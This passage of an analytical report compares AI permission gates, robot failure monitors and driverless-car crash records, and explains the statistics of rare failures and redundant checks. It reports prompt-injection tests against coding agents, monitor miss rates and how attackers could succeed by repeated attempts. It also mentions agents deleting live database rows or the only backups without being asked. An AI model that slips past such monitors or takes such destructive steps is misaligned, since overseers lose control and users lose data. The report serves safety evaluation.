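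Other changes could help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks so that they don't tire, having someone who doesn't benefit from an approval make the decision, and dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A prompt could also show which files a command would change. These measures take time, which auto mode is supposed to save, but a company may think them worthwhile for its most dangerous actions.

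Anthropic accepts that its classifier is no replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. The tester study shows that auto mode is better than ordinary prompts as people typically use them. The study didn't include a careful, well-informed reviewer, so it can't show whether auto mode is better or worse than one.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

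Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there are 1,000 sessions of each kind, and serious harm occurs in six of each. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the percentages will be 6% and 2.4% even though both modes are equally safe. Differences in flagging could also hide part of auto mode's advantage. To find out, Anthropic would have to publish how many sessions of each kind it flagged, and check a random sample of the rest.

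The users also differed. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so the people using it had chosen it, and they may have been more experienced or have used it for safer work. For these reasons the session analysis is weaker evidence than the tester study on whether auto mode prevents harm. But it avoids the tester study's main weakness, because the code and the consequences were real. The results of the two studies point in the same direction.

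### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic sells the product, and it designed and scored both comparisons. It also has a commercial reason to reduce interruptions, because among its Team and Enterprise customers, people using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. It paid outside companies for further tests, but these compare auto mode with earlier versions and other products, not with people.

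Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. The improvement therefore extended to attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

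Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models. Almost all of the resistance came from the models themselves, so the perfect score is very little evidence of how well the permission gate works.

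### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Driverless cars have a much longer record, and their failures are easier to count. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over that distance. There were also 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle.

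Waymo's crash counts come from reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires from every operator. Waymo calculates the human crash rate for comparison from police crash records and estimated total mileage in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to dense districts because crash rates are higher there and its cars drive there most.

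It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two ordinary cars adds two vehicles to the human total, but a collision between a Waymo and an ordinary car adds only one to Waymo's. Since the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, counting human crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The last step adjusts for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of the total. This correction raises the human rate by nearly half. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The airbag comparison needs no such correction and also gives 82%, so the result doesn't depend on the correction.

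### What independent analysts found

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. They removed Waymo's minor crashes instead of estimating how many human crashes went unreported. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise all three discussed the case.

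From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. The cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. The two analyses are most directly comparable on injuries.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all areas | 0.67 | 0.28 |
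| Human drivers, all areas | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 81% lower |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Human drivers, San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Difference | 90% lower | 76% lower |

The overall reductions agree closely, but the rates behind them differ. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is five times as high as that of Teoh and colleagues. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of this gap. Geography probably explains much of the rest, since Waymo weights its figure towards the streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas. Their San Francisco result is also based on only five Waymo injury crashes. The reduction is well established, but its size in any one city depends heavily on which human drivers the analysts choose for comparison.

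The IIHS study is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and operators write the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the descriptions and compared the results with other data in the same reports. Among crashes with a recorded injury, the model classified 7.5% as too minor to report because the description never mentioned the injury. Readers who rely on descriptions may therefore undercount a company's crashes somewhat, but correcting an error of this size would leave most of a 68% gap.

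Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because fewer people can be hurt in them. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes had nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of crashes involving driverless cars from all operators caused an injury, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity. That percentage doesn't apply to Waymo's whole advantage, which also comes from having fewer crashes. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the airbag comparison shows a similar reduction. An empty car that injures nobody also benefits the public, unless robotaxis add a lot of traffic.

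One company's good safety record is little evidence that another company's cars are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, while its competitor Cruise had a much higher one. Most operators don't publish enough mileage data for anyone to repeat the comparison today.

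### The average driver and the careful one

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving aggressively. A driverless car could crash less often than this average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues therefore warn that crashing less often than humans does not make a driverless service "safe".

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) seeks a benchmark based on a normally safe driver, rather than on drivers only at their worst. In simulations, Waymo compares its software with an unimpaired driver who is looking at the hazard. It can't calculate a crash rate for such a driver because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition.

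Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury insurance claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars, which have better safety features. Those features therefore explain little of the difference. But people driving recent cars can still be drunk or distracted, so this comparison doesn't show how Waymo would do against a careful driver.

The right benchmark depends on the decision. A city that wants fewer injuries should compare robotaxis with the drivers they would replace, including the bad ones. A careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi home needs to know how it compares with careful driving.

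### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It begins with an overall claim and divides it into smaller ones, usually about individual hazards. Each smaller claim comes with a standard for what is acceptable and evidence that the system meets it. Waymo's overall claim, for example, is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk.

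The record from service is only part of this evidence. Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover several versions of its software and hardware, and a new version has no record. Waymo therefore decides before release whether a version is safe enough, and later uses the crash comparison to check that its methods work. It can use simulation for the decision before release. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

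A company could write a safety case for a permission gate in the same way. It might claim that switching from manual prompts to auto mode will not make an agent destroy data more often. The tester study would support one part of the argument, that the classifier recognises clearly dangerous commands more often than people do. The company would also have to show that its own developers are no more careful than the testers, and that the classifier receives the information it needs. If its project folders contain files that control live systems, the argument would fail there, because the classifier never receives edits to those files.

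Writing the argument down in this way gives an outside assessor specific assumptions to challenge, which a single figure such as 89% does not. The argument may still be wrong, and the company that wants to release the product usually writes it.

### When the old part was an interlock

A component that replaces hardware should be compared with that hardware, not with a tired person. The Therac-25's software may well have checked the turntable more reliably than a busy operator would have, but it replaced the Therac-20's independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, which had stopped the same kind of error from hurting anyone.

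The miss rates given so far show how much the choice matters. They come from very different tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Check | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|
| No permission checks | 100% |
| Testers reading Claude Code prompts | 86% |
| Auto mode on the same commands | 11% |
| Operator in a well-designed plant, as HSE assumes | 10% |
| Pressure trip | About 0.1% |

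Auto mode is a large improvement for the quarter of Claude Code sessions that used to start with no checks. In a plant, a component with the same miss rate would be about a hundred times worse than the pressure trip. A developer who replaced a sandbox that has no network access with a classifier would also lose protection, because the sandbox blocks direct uploads whatever the command looks like.

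People who favour judging by record can accept this, because their rule is to compare a component with whatever it replaces. They can also point out that a fixed limit protects nobody once frustrated users switch it off. That is a good reason to use a classifier where a sandbox is impractical. It is a much weaker reason in a plant, where staff can't remove a trip by clicking a button.

### A study that would settle the comparison

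An outside group could study permission gates by recruiting developers working on their own projects and randomly assigning them to ordinary prompts, auto mode, or a few prompts that explain what a command would do. Random assignment would prevent experienced users from all ending up in one group. The researchers could insert dangerous commands as Anthropic did, by changing only the text of a prompt, but would include ambiguous ones that only someone familiar with the project could recognise as dangerous. They would also count the harmless actions each check blocked and look for real harm in every session, not only flagged ones. Developers would have to know that test prompts might appear, so the researchers should make them rare and run the study for months, until people stopped expecting them. Serious harm is also rare, so the study would need a very large number of sessions.

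Most of the method for judging driverless cars by their record already exists, but the data needed to apply it is missing. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. They also want regulators to record injuries on the scale police use and to describe damage in standard terms, so that analysts would no longer have to judge each crash from the operator's account.

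## How small a failure rate can be shown, and whether extra checks lower it

A record with no failures supports a low failure rate only if it covers enough cases. Suppose a check has faced 100 dangerous cases and missed none. Its true miss rate could still be 2%, because a check with that rate has about a 13% chance of missing none of 100 cases. A true rate of 5% is hard to reconcile with the record, because the chance would then be only 0.6%.

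### The rule of three

Statisticians usually draw the line at a chance of 5%. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still fits the record is the one that solves this equation:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

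p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no misses in n cases can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. For 100 cases, that limit is about 3%. A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

The rule also gives the length of test that a claim requires, shown below for the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508.

| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Demands needed without a failure |
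|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 (SIL 1) | About 30 |
| Below 1 in 100 (SIL 2) | About 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 (SIL 3) | About 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 (SIL 4) | About 30,000 |

A plant that needs its pressure trip ten times a year would take 300 years to collect the evidence for SIL 3. Engineers instead calculate the trip's failure rate from the measured wear of its parts. They have no such calculation for a neural network, so they depend much more on counting its failures.

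### A billionth of a failure per hour

The same rule applies to operating time. If a system runs for T hours without failing, its failure rate is probably below 3/T per hour. Civil aircraft often need critical systems that fail less than once in a billion hours, and showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

The requirement is less excessive than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system that meets it still has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance of a failure in any of them is higher.

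Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, published a similar argument the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten at once.

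Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a test takes a tenth of a second per input, testers could in 16 days cover a system that receives one input a month. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so the same test would run no faster than real flight. Testers also have to check whether each output was correct, which may take longer than producing it.

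Another approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini show diminishing returns in failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6, while total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the results for one experimental program and found that its developers would have to remove 23 faults, and that the last one alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

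Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what an observer should expect after a period without failures. If the observer has no other reason to trust the program, the chance that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million. An observer can be confident of the million hours only if they had strong grounds for confidence before the test.

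Those grounds might come from the method used to build the program, such as the practices that IEC 61508 prescribes for a SIL. But if all n products built with a method have succeeded, the same reasoning puts the next product's chance of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) call it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still do not agree on what following its practices shows about the reliability achieved. The standard does recommend statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

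They write in their retrospective that computers had since become fast and cheap enough to simulate very long tests, so the number of test hours mattered less. The doubt was now whether the simulation behaves like the real plant or aircraft, and whether the program that checks the results does so correctly. They also object to readers attributing a fixed limit to them, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can realistically collect.

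If a requirement lies beyond that limit, Littlewood and Strigini think the owners' two honest options are to leave the system out of service or to openly accept a less demanding requirement at first, which is a political decision about risk. They found that requirements were becoming stricter instead. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was required to have a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷, and the requirement for a proposed later reactor was 10⁻⁹.

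### Nine misses in 52 cases

Published miss rates for permission gates are high enough that a few hundred test cases can give a useful estimate. Headline figures from smaller tests are less precise than they look. Anthropic's 17% miss rate, for example, comes from about nine misses in 52 cases.

The Wilson interval gives the range of true miss rates that fit this result, here about 9% to 30%. It includes every rate p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 17%. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/52), measures how much the share of misses in 52 cases typically varies around p. The gate could therefore be about as reliable as HSE's well-trained plant operator, who fails on 10% of demands, or it could fail about three times as often.

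Most textbooks calculate the standard error from the observed share of misses. If there are no misses, that share and its standard error are both zero, which gives an absurd result of 0% plus or minus 0%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the problem by simulating tests with known success rates. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and intervals from smaller tests contained it less often. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

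### No successes in 720 attempts

Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of the three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The rule of three puts the success rate for each model below 3/720, or about 0.4%. This limit assumes that the attempts were independent, but the company ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. A model that ignores a planted instruction once will probably ignore it again in the same scenario. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would amount to 72 observations per model, and the limit would be 3/72, or about 4%.

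The right figure lies in between, and depends on how much the outcome varies from run to run. For predicting how the models would handle a new attack, a figure close to 4% is more appropriate, because repeating old scenarios reveals little about different ones. The 5.83% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has the same problem, since the 42 successful attempts behind it could have come from as few as five scenarios.

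*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a correction for related test items, which increases the standard error when items in the same group tend to succeed or fail together. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), models attempted each of 15 tasks five times. Intervals that treated the 75 attempts as independent were typically about 1.5 times too narrow. Because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, the 75 attempts were about as informative as 33 independent ones. The correction doesn't work when no attempt fails, because it depends on variation in the results. Counting tasks instead of attempts is then a simple and cautious substitute.

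The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. According to Anthropic, the attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the models tested. An attacker who can practise on the current model may find attacks that work much better. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each independent attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

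### When the model or its use changes

Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results on August 7, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, which Anthropic noted could change the results.

Strictly, a change restarts the count. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault may introduce another, with no limit to how much worse the new one could be. Apollo Research found a mild case when it tested auto mode. The strengthened classifier missed about 2% of the attacks that the old version had caught. If the old version missed 12%, as it did across all of Apollo's attacks, then it had caught roughly a quarter of the attacks that the new version missed.

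When a change is small, engineers usually carry over some confidence from earlier tests. In ordinary software, they can often show that a change to one function leaves others unaffected. Retraining a neural network may alter every parameter, so they cannot identify a part that the old tests still cover. Even for handwritten software, Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

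A company that rents a model may not know when the model has changed. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) warns that providers update the systems that run their models, and that error rates measured on such models should be treated as temporary.

A component's overall failure rate can change with its use, even if the component stays the same. Suppose a permission gate misses 5% of attempts to upload secrets and 40% of attempts to delete other people's files. If 90% of dangerous actions are uploads and 10% are deletions, the gate misses 8.5% overall. If another team uses the same gate and its dangerous actions are split evenly between the two, the rate is 22.5%. To calculate the new rate, the company needs the miss rate for each category, not just the overall 8.5%.

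### Conformal prediction

A robot's monitor typically gives each run a failure score, and its developers have to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold so that the false alarm rate is known in advance. It can also supply the allowance for errors in a measured distance.

Suppose the developers want false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs. They record 99 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the 90th smallest of these 99 scores. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds the threshold.

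The argument for using the 90th score does not depend on how the network works. The next successful run brings the number of scores from 99 to 100. If that run takes place under the same conditions as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the ten highest, which has a 10 in 100 chance. In general, with n scores and an error target α, developers take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

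The 10% is an average over many sets of calibration runs. With any one set of 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate will usually be between about 5% and 16%. Developers who need more certainty have to collect more runs or choose a higher threshold.

Conformal prediction also requires many runs when the error target is small, so it doesn't remove the limits on testing. To allow a false alarm in only 1 in 1,000 successful runs, developers need at least 999 scores, because with fewer the formula requires a score higher than any they have recorded.

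A more serious weakness is that a threshold calibrated on successful runs limits only false alarms. A monitor that produced random scores would still satisfy the guarantee, but it would raise an alarm in 10% of failed runs, the same rate as in successful ones, and miss the other 90% of failures.

### Robot monitors in 2026

Some real monitors are not much better than random ones. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, tested monitors on three different kinds of small robot-control networks. In simulation, two of the networks pushed a block to a target position, and the third passed a cube between two robot arms. Gupta used recorded demonstrations to set limits on the robots' commands, with conformal prediction for the range of each command and the 99th percentile for speed, measured as the change from one command to the next. The conformal limits met their 95% target, containing 97.9%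 of the commands in demonstrations that Gupta had set aside.

Gupta then checked whether several measures of a robot's movement could separate failed runs from successful ones. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run looks worse on that measure than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measure | VQ-BeT (picks from a set of learned movements) | Diffusion Policy (refines random numbers into a movement) | ACT (outputs short stretches of movement) |
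|---|---|---|---|
| How often the movement reverses direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerkiness | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Breaches of the speed limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Jerkiness was a good sign of failure for VQ-BeT but useless for Diffusion Policy, which fails smoothly. Gupta calls a speed limit the most common safety check in code for running VLAs, but breaches of the limit predicted failure at or below chance level for two of the three networks. ACT failed in 38% of its runs, mostly through movements that were physically acceptable but did not complete the task. With Diffusion Policy, successful runs contained slightly more breaches because the robot moved more boldly when it was succeeding. A speed limit can still make a collision gentler, but breaches of it are a poor warning that a task is going wrong.

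The frequency of reversals worked for all three networks, probably because a robot that keeps changing direction is making no progress. But Gupta calculated it over complete runs, so the scores do not show that a monitor could have raised the alarm in time.

Gupta also reports that enforcing the limits caused no statistically significant drop in success. For ACT, success fell from 62% to 56% with 50 runs in each condition. With samples that small, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 25 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so the result is weak evidence that the limits do not reduce success.

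Other monitors read a VLA's internal activity instead of its commands. Their guarantee depends on whether the robot's working conditions match those of the calibration runs (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026, *SAFECAST*). New lighting, clutter or a reworded instruction can shift the scores of both successful and failed runs, making the threshold set during calibration inaccurate.

To address this, they created such changes on purpose by adding distracting objects to the scene and paraphrasing the instructions. They then ran the robot again and used these runs both to train the monitor and to set its threshold. This improved on an existing monitor, SAFE, in simulation and on a real robot arm, but the real-arm results were still weak. On a measure called F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, SAFE scored 0.41 with one VLA and the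 new method scored 0.54. A monitor that predicted failure every time would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With a second VLA, the new method scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) address the missing guarantee on detecting failures. They point out that most earlier monitors limit only false alarms, although a missed failure may matter more in dangerous settings. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, is calibrated on both failed and successful runs. People marked when the robot made an obvious mistake or stopped making progress in each failed run, and an alarm counts as a detection only if it comes by then. The method then looks for a threshold that meets both a false-alarm target and a detection target with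 high probability.

On tasks like those used for calibration, VLA-TuG met both targets in every run in which it certified a threshold. Earlier monitors did so in 57% to 71% of such runs. On unfamiliar tasks, VLA-TuG met its false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of certified runs, depending on the setting, compared with 0% to 21% for the earlier monitors. This is a large improvement, but a robot's owner needs the monitor most on unfamiliar tasks, where the guarantee can fail more than half the time.

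### Two checks with a shared weakness

If one check is not reliable enough, designers can add another. Suppose two permission checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and either can block an action. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 10% × 10% = 1% of dangerous actions.

Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses have a cause that defeats both checks, such as a misleading file name. These common-cause failures let 2% of dangerous actions through. Each check also misses another 8% independently, and these misses coincide in 8% × 8%, or 0.64%, of cases. Together the two checks miss about 2.6% of dangerous actions.

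| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |

The third and fourth checks add cost but almost no safety, because the shared cause makes them fail too. The pressure trip's two shutdown valves can also fail together from a shared cause, and engineers assume that a tenth of their dangerous failures happen this way.

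### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Programs written by separate teams from one specification tend to fail on the same inputs, though engineers once hoped the teams would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for this in 1986 by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on average on 7 inputs in 10,000, and that several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later experiments by other researchers confirmed the result.

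Teams can make the same mistake because they misunderstand the specification in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini add that even if the teams have nothing in common, their programs can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. If 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on no others, then each program fails on 0.5% of all inputs. Both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs, which is 100 times the 0.0025% expected if their failures were independent.

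Two camera networks from different companies could easily have this problem, since darkness, glare and unusual clothing make pedestrians harder for both to recognise.

Engineers also cannot establish independence by testing when failures are rare. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

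### Language models that vote

He and Yu tested having language models vote on changes to cloud infrastructure. In one example, an agent has to free disk space and finds a folder of backups named "active". It takes the name to mean that the backups are still in progress and decides to delete them, but they are the only copies from which the database could be restored. The agent has permission to delete files and the command is valid, so a check of permissions and syntax would allow the deletion.

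Their system sends each proposed change to a panel of two, four or seven checking agents, with larger panels for riskier changes. The agents run on different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. The system gives more weight to agents that have been reliable, and certain roles can veto a change. None of the agents can carry out a change. A separate program does that after verifying that the right panel voted and that the votes meet the required threshold. Typical decisions took between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds.

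| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel using different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Voting by copies of one model did little to reduce unsafe approvals, whereas the mixed panel approved almost nothing unsafe. He and Yu also simulated both panels while varying the correlation between the agents' errors. The one-model panel's simulated rate of unsafe approvals rose from 4.9% with unrelated errors to 21.0% when the agents always erred together. Its measured rate was also 21.0%, so the copies behaved much like a single voter. The mixed panel's simulated rate rose from 0.1% to 8.4% over the same range.

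The comparison probably overstates the benefit of diversity. The one-model panel used a compact, fast model, while the mixed panel could also use two of the most capable general-purpose models, so some of the mixed panel's advantage may come from better judges. Specialised roles also reduced unsafe approvals, which rose from 0.3% to 14.8% when He and Yu replaced those roles with generic ones.

The 0.3% also rests on few cases, with two approvals in 600 trials (120 unsafe scenarios run five times each). He and Yu calculated an interval of 0% to 0.8% by repeatedly resampling the scenarios. This accounts for the repeated runs, but resampling can only reproduce failures that have already occurred, and Bowyer and colleagues found that such intervals are too narrow in small tests. Even if the panel had approved nothing unsafe in 120 scenarios, the rule of three would support only a rate below 2.5%.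 The scenarios were also synthetic, and the two researchers who built the system also checked which ones counted as unsafe.

The agents on a mixed panel can still make the same mistake, because they all receive the proposing agent's record of what it observed. If the measurements in that record are out of date or an attacker has tampered with them, every model may reach the same wrong conclusion.

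### Who may overrule whom

The rule for combining votes matters as much as the number of checks. For example, three independent checks might each miss 10% of dangerous actions and block 5% of harmless ones.

| Rule for blocking an action | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10% | 5% |
| Any of the three can block | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of the three must agree | 2.8% | 0.7% |
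| All three must agree | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Requiring two votes improves both rates, which is why the pressure trip acts when two of its three transmitters agree. If the three checks always made the same errors, every row would show 10% and 5%.

Requiring all the checks to agree makes the miss rate worse than that of a single check. The same happens when a second check reviews only the actions that the first has blocked, as in Claude Code's two-stage classifier. If the first stage misses a share m of dangerous actions and the second wrongly releases a share r of those it receives, the total miss rate is:

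m + (1 − m) × r

This rate can't be lower than m, even if the second stage is perfect and whether or not the errors are independent. In Anthropic's figures, m is 6.6% and r is about 11%, which gives the 17% the company reports.

The arrangement is still reasonable for its purpose of reducing interruptions. To reduce misses, the second stage would have to examine actions that the first has allowed and be able to block them. It would then run on nearly every action, which would take more computation, and it would add false alarms.

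### A simple check that may have no faults

Littlewood and Strigini suggest that engineers estimate the chance that a component has no faults, as well as its failure rate. They mention "asymmetric" pairs, in which one part is simple enough that it may have no faults.

Suppose a complex check fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and engineers put the chance that a simple second check contains any fault at 1 in 100. Both can fail on the same demand only if the complex check fails and the simple one is faulty. Whether the simple check contains a fault is fixed when it is built and does not depend on how hard a particular demand is, so the engineers can multiply the two figures to get a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 that both fail. They could not multiply two ordinary failure rates in this way, because hard inputs may make both checks fail.

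This gives a numerical reason to pair a learned component with a small fixed monitor rather than a second network. A few lines of code that compare a measured distance with a stopping distance may well be free of faults, and engineers may be able to prove it. Nobody could defend a similar estimate for a large pedestrian-recognition network, which almost certainly misreads some images.

The 1 in 100 figure is a judgement that engineers would have to support with proofs, reviews and the record of similar programs. Littlewood and Strigini complain that hardly anyone collects that record, for example by counting how often a supposedly proved property turns out to be false. The calculation leaves out failures of anything the two checks share, such as a distance sensor or a power supply. A fault-free monitor enforces only the limit its designers gave it, so it offers no protection if they chose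 the wrong one.

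## Whether safe limits can be written down and a safe state exists

Engineers can write a speed limit as a single comparison. New Chinese national standards for humanoid robots, described in Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026), recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people and take effect on April 1, 2027. A controller can compare the robot's speed with 0.5 whatever the robot is doing. Applying the limit only near people requires detecting them, but a robot that can't do that reliably can stay below 0.5 metres per second everywhere.

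No such comparison exists for carrying a cup of water over a laptop. The same movement is harmless if the cup is empty or a chopping board lies underneath. Deleting a branch of code may be routine or disastrous, depending on whose branch it is and what the user meant. Most of the mistakes Anthropic's classifier made were about whether the user had consented. Before engineers can enforce a limit on hazards like these, they have to translate the meaning of an action into something a program can check.

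Designers can sometimes set safe limits without a learned component. A company can record who created each branch and forbid an agent to delete anybody else's. That rule would have stopped many of the dangerous actions in Ji and colleagues' test, though it wouldn't help a user whose own branch holds the only copy of last week's work. Railway avoided having to define a harmful deletion by delaying every deletion for 48 hours. A delay like this can't be applied to physical damage, such as water spilled on a laptop, so robotics researchers have tried to write rules that define harmful actions.

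### From a written standard to a distance rule

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, start from the text of ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. A language model picks out the quantities that determine how far a robot must stay from a person. They go into a rule, which engineers are supposed to verify:

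d ≥ v × T + 1.5 × b

Here d is the distance between robot and person, v is their highest closing speed, T is the time from taking a picture to deciding to stop, and b is the robot's longest braking distance. Once the robot is running, a neural network finds people in the camera images, and ordinary code works out their distance and makes the robot stop, slow down or continue at full speed. The language model has no role at this stage.

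Two small computers do this in parallel and monitor each other, so one can continue if the other fails. Over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, T averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds and never exceeded 58. When the researchers caused faults, the system detected a hung processor within about 2 milliseconds and a drop in voltage within 38.

These tests measured how quickly the system responds, but not how often the network misses a person. The second computer won't help when that happens if both computers run the same network, as the symmetrical design suggests they do.

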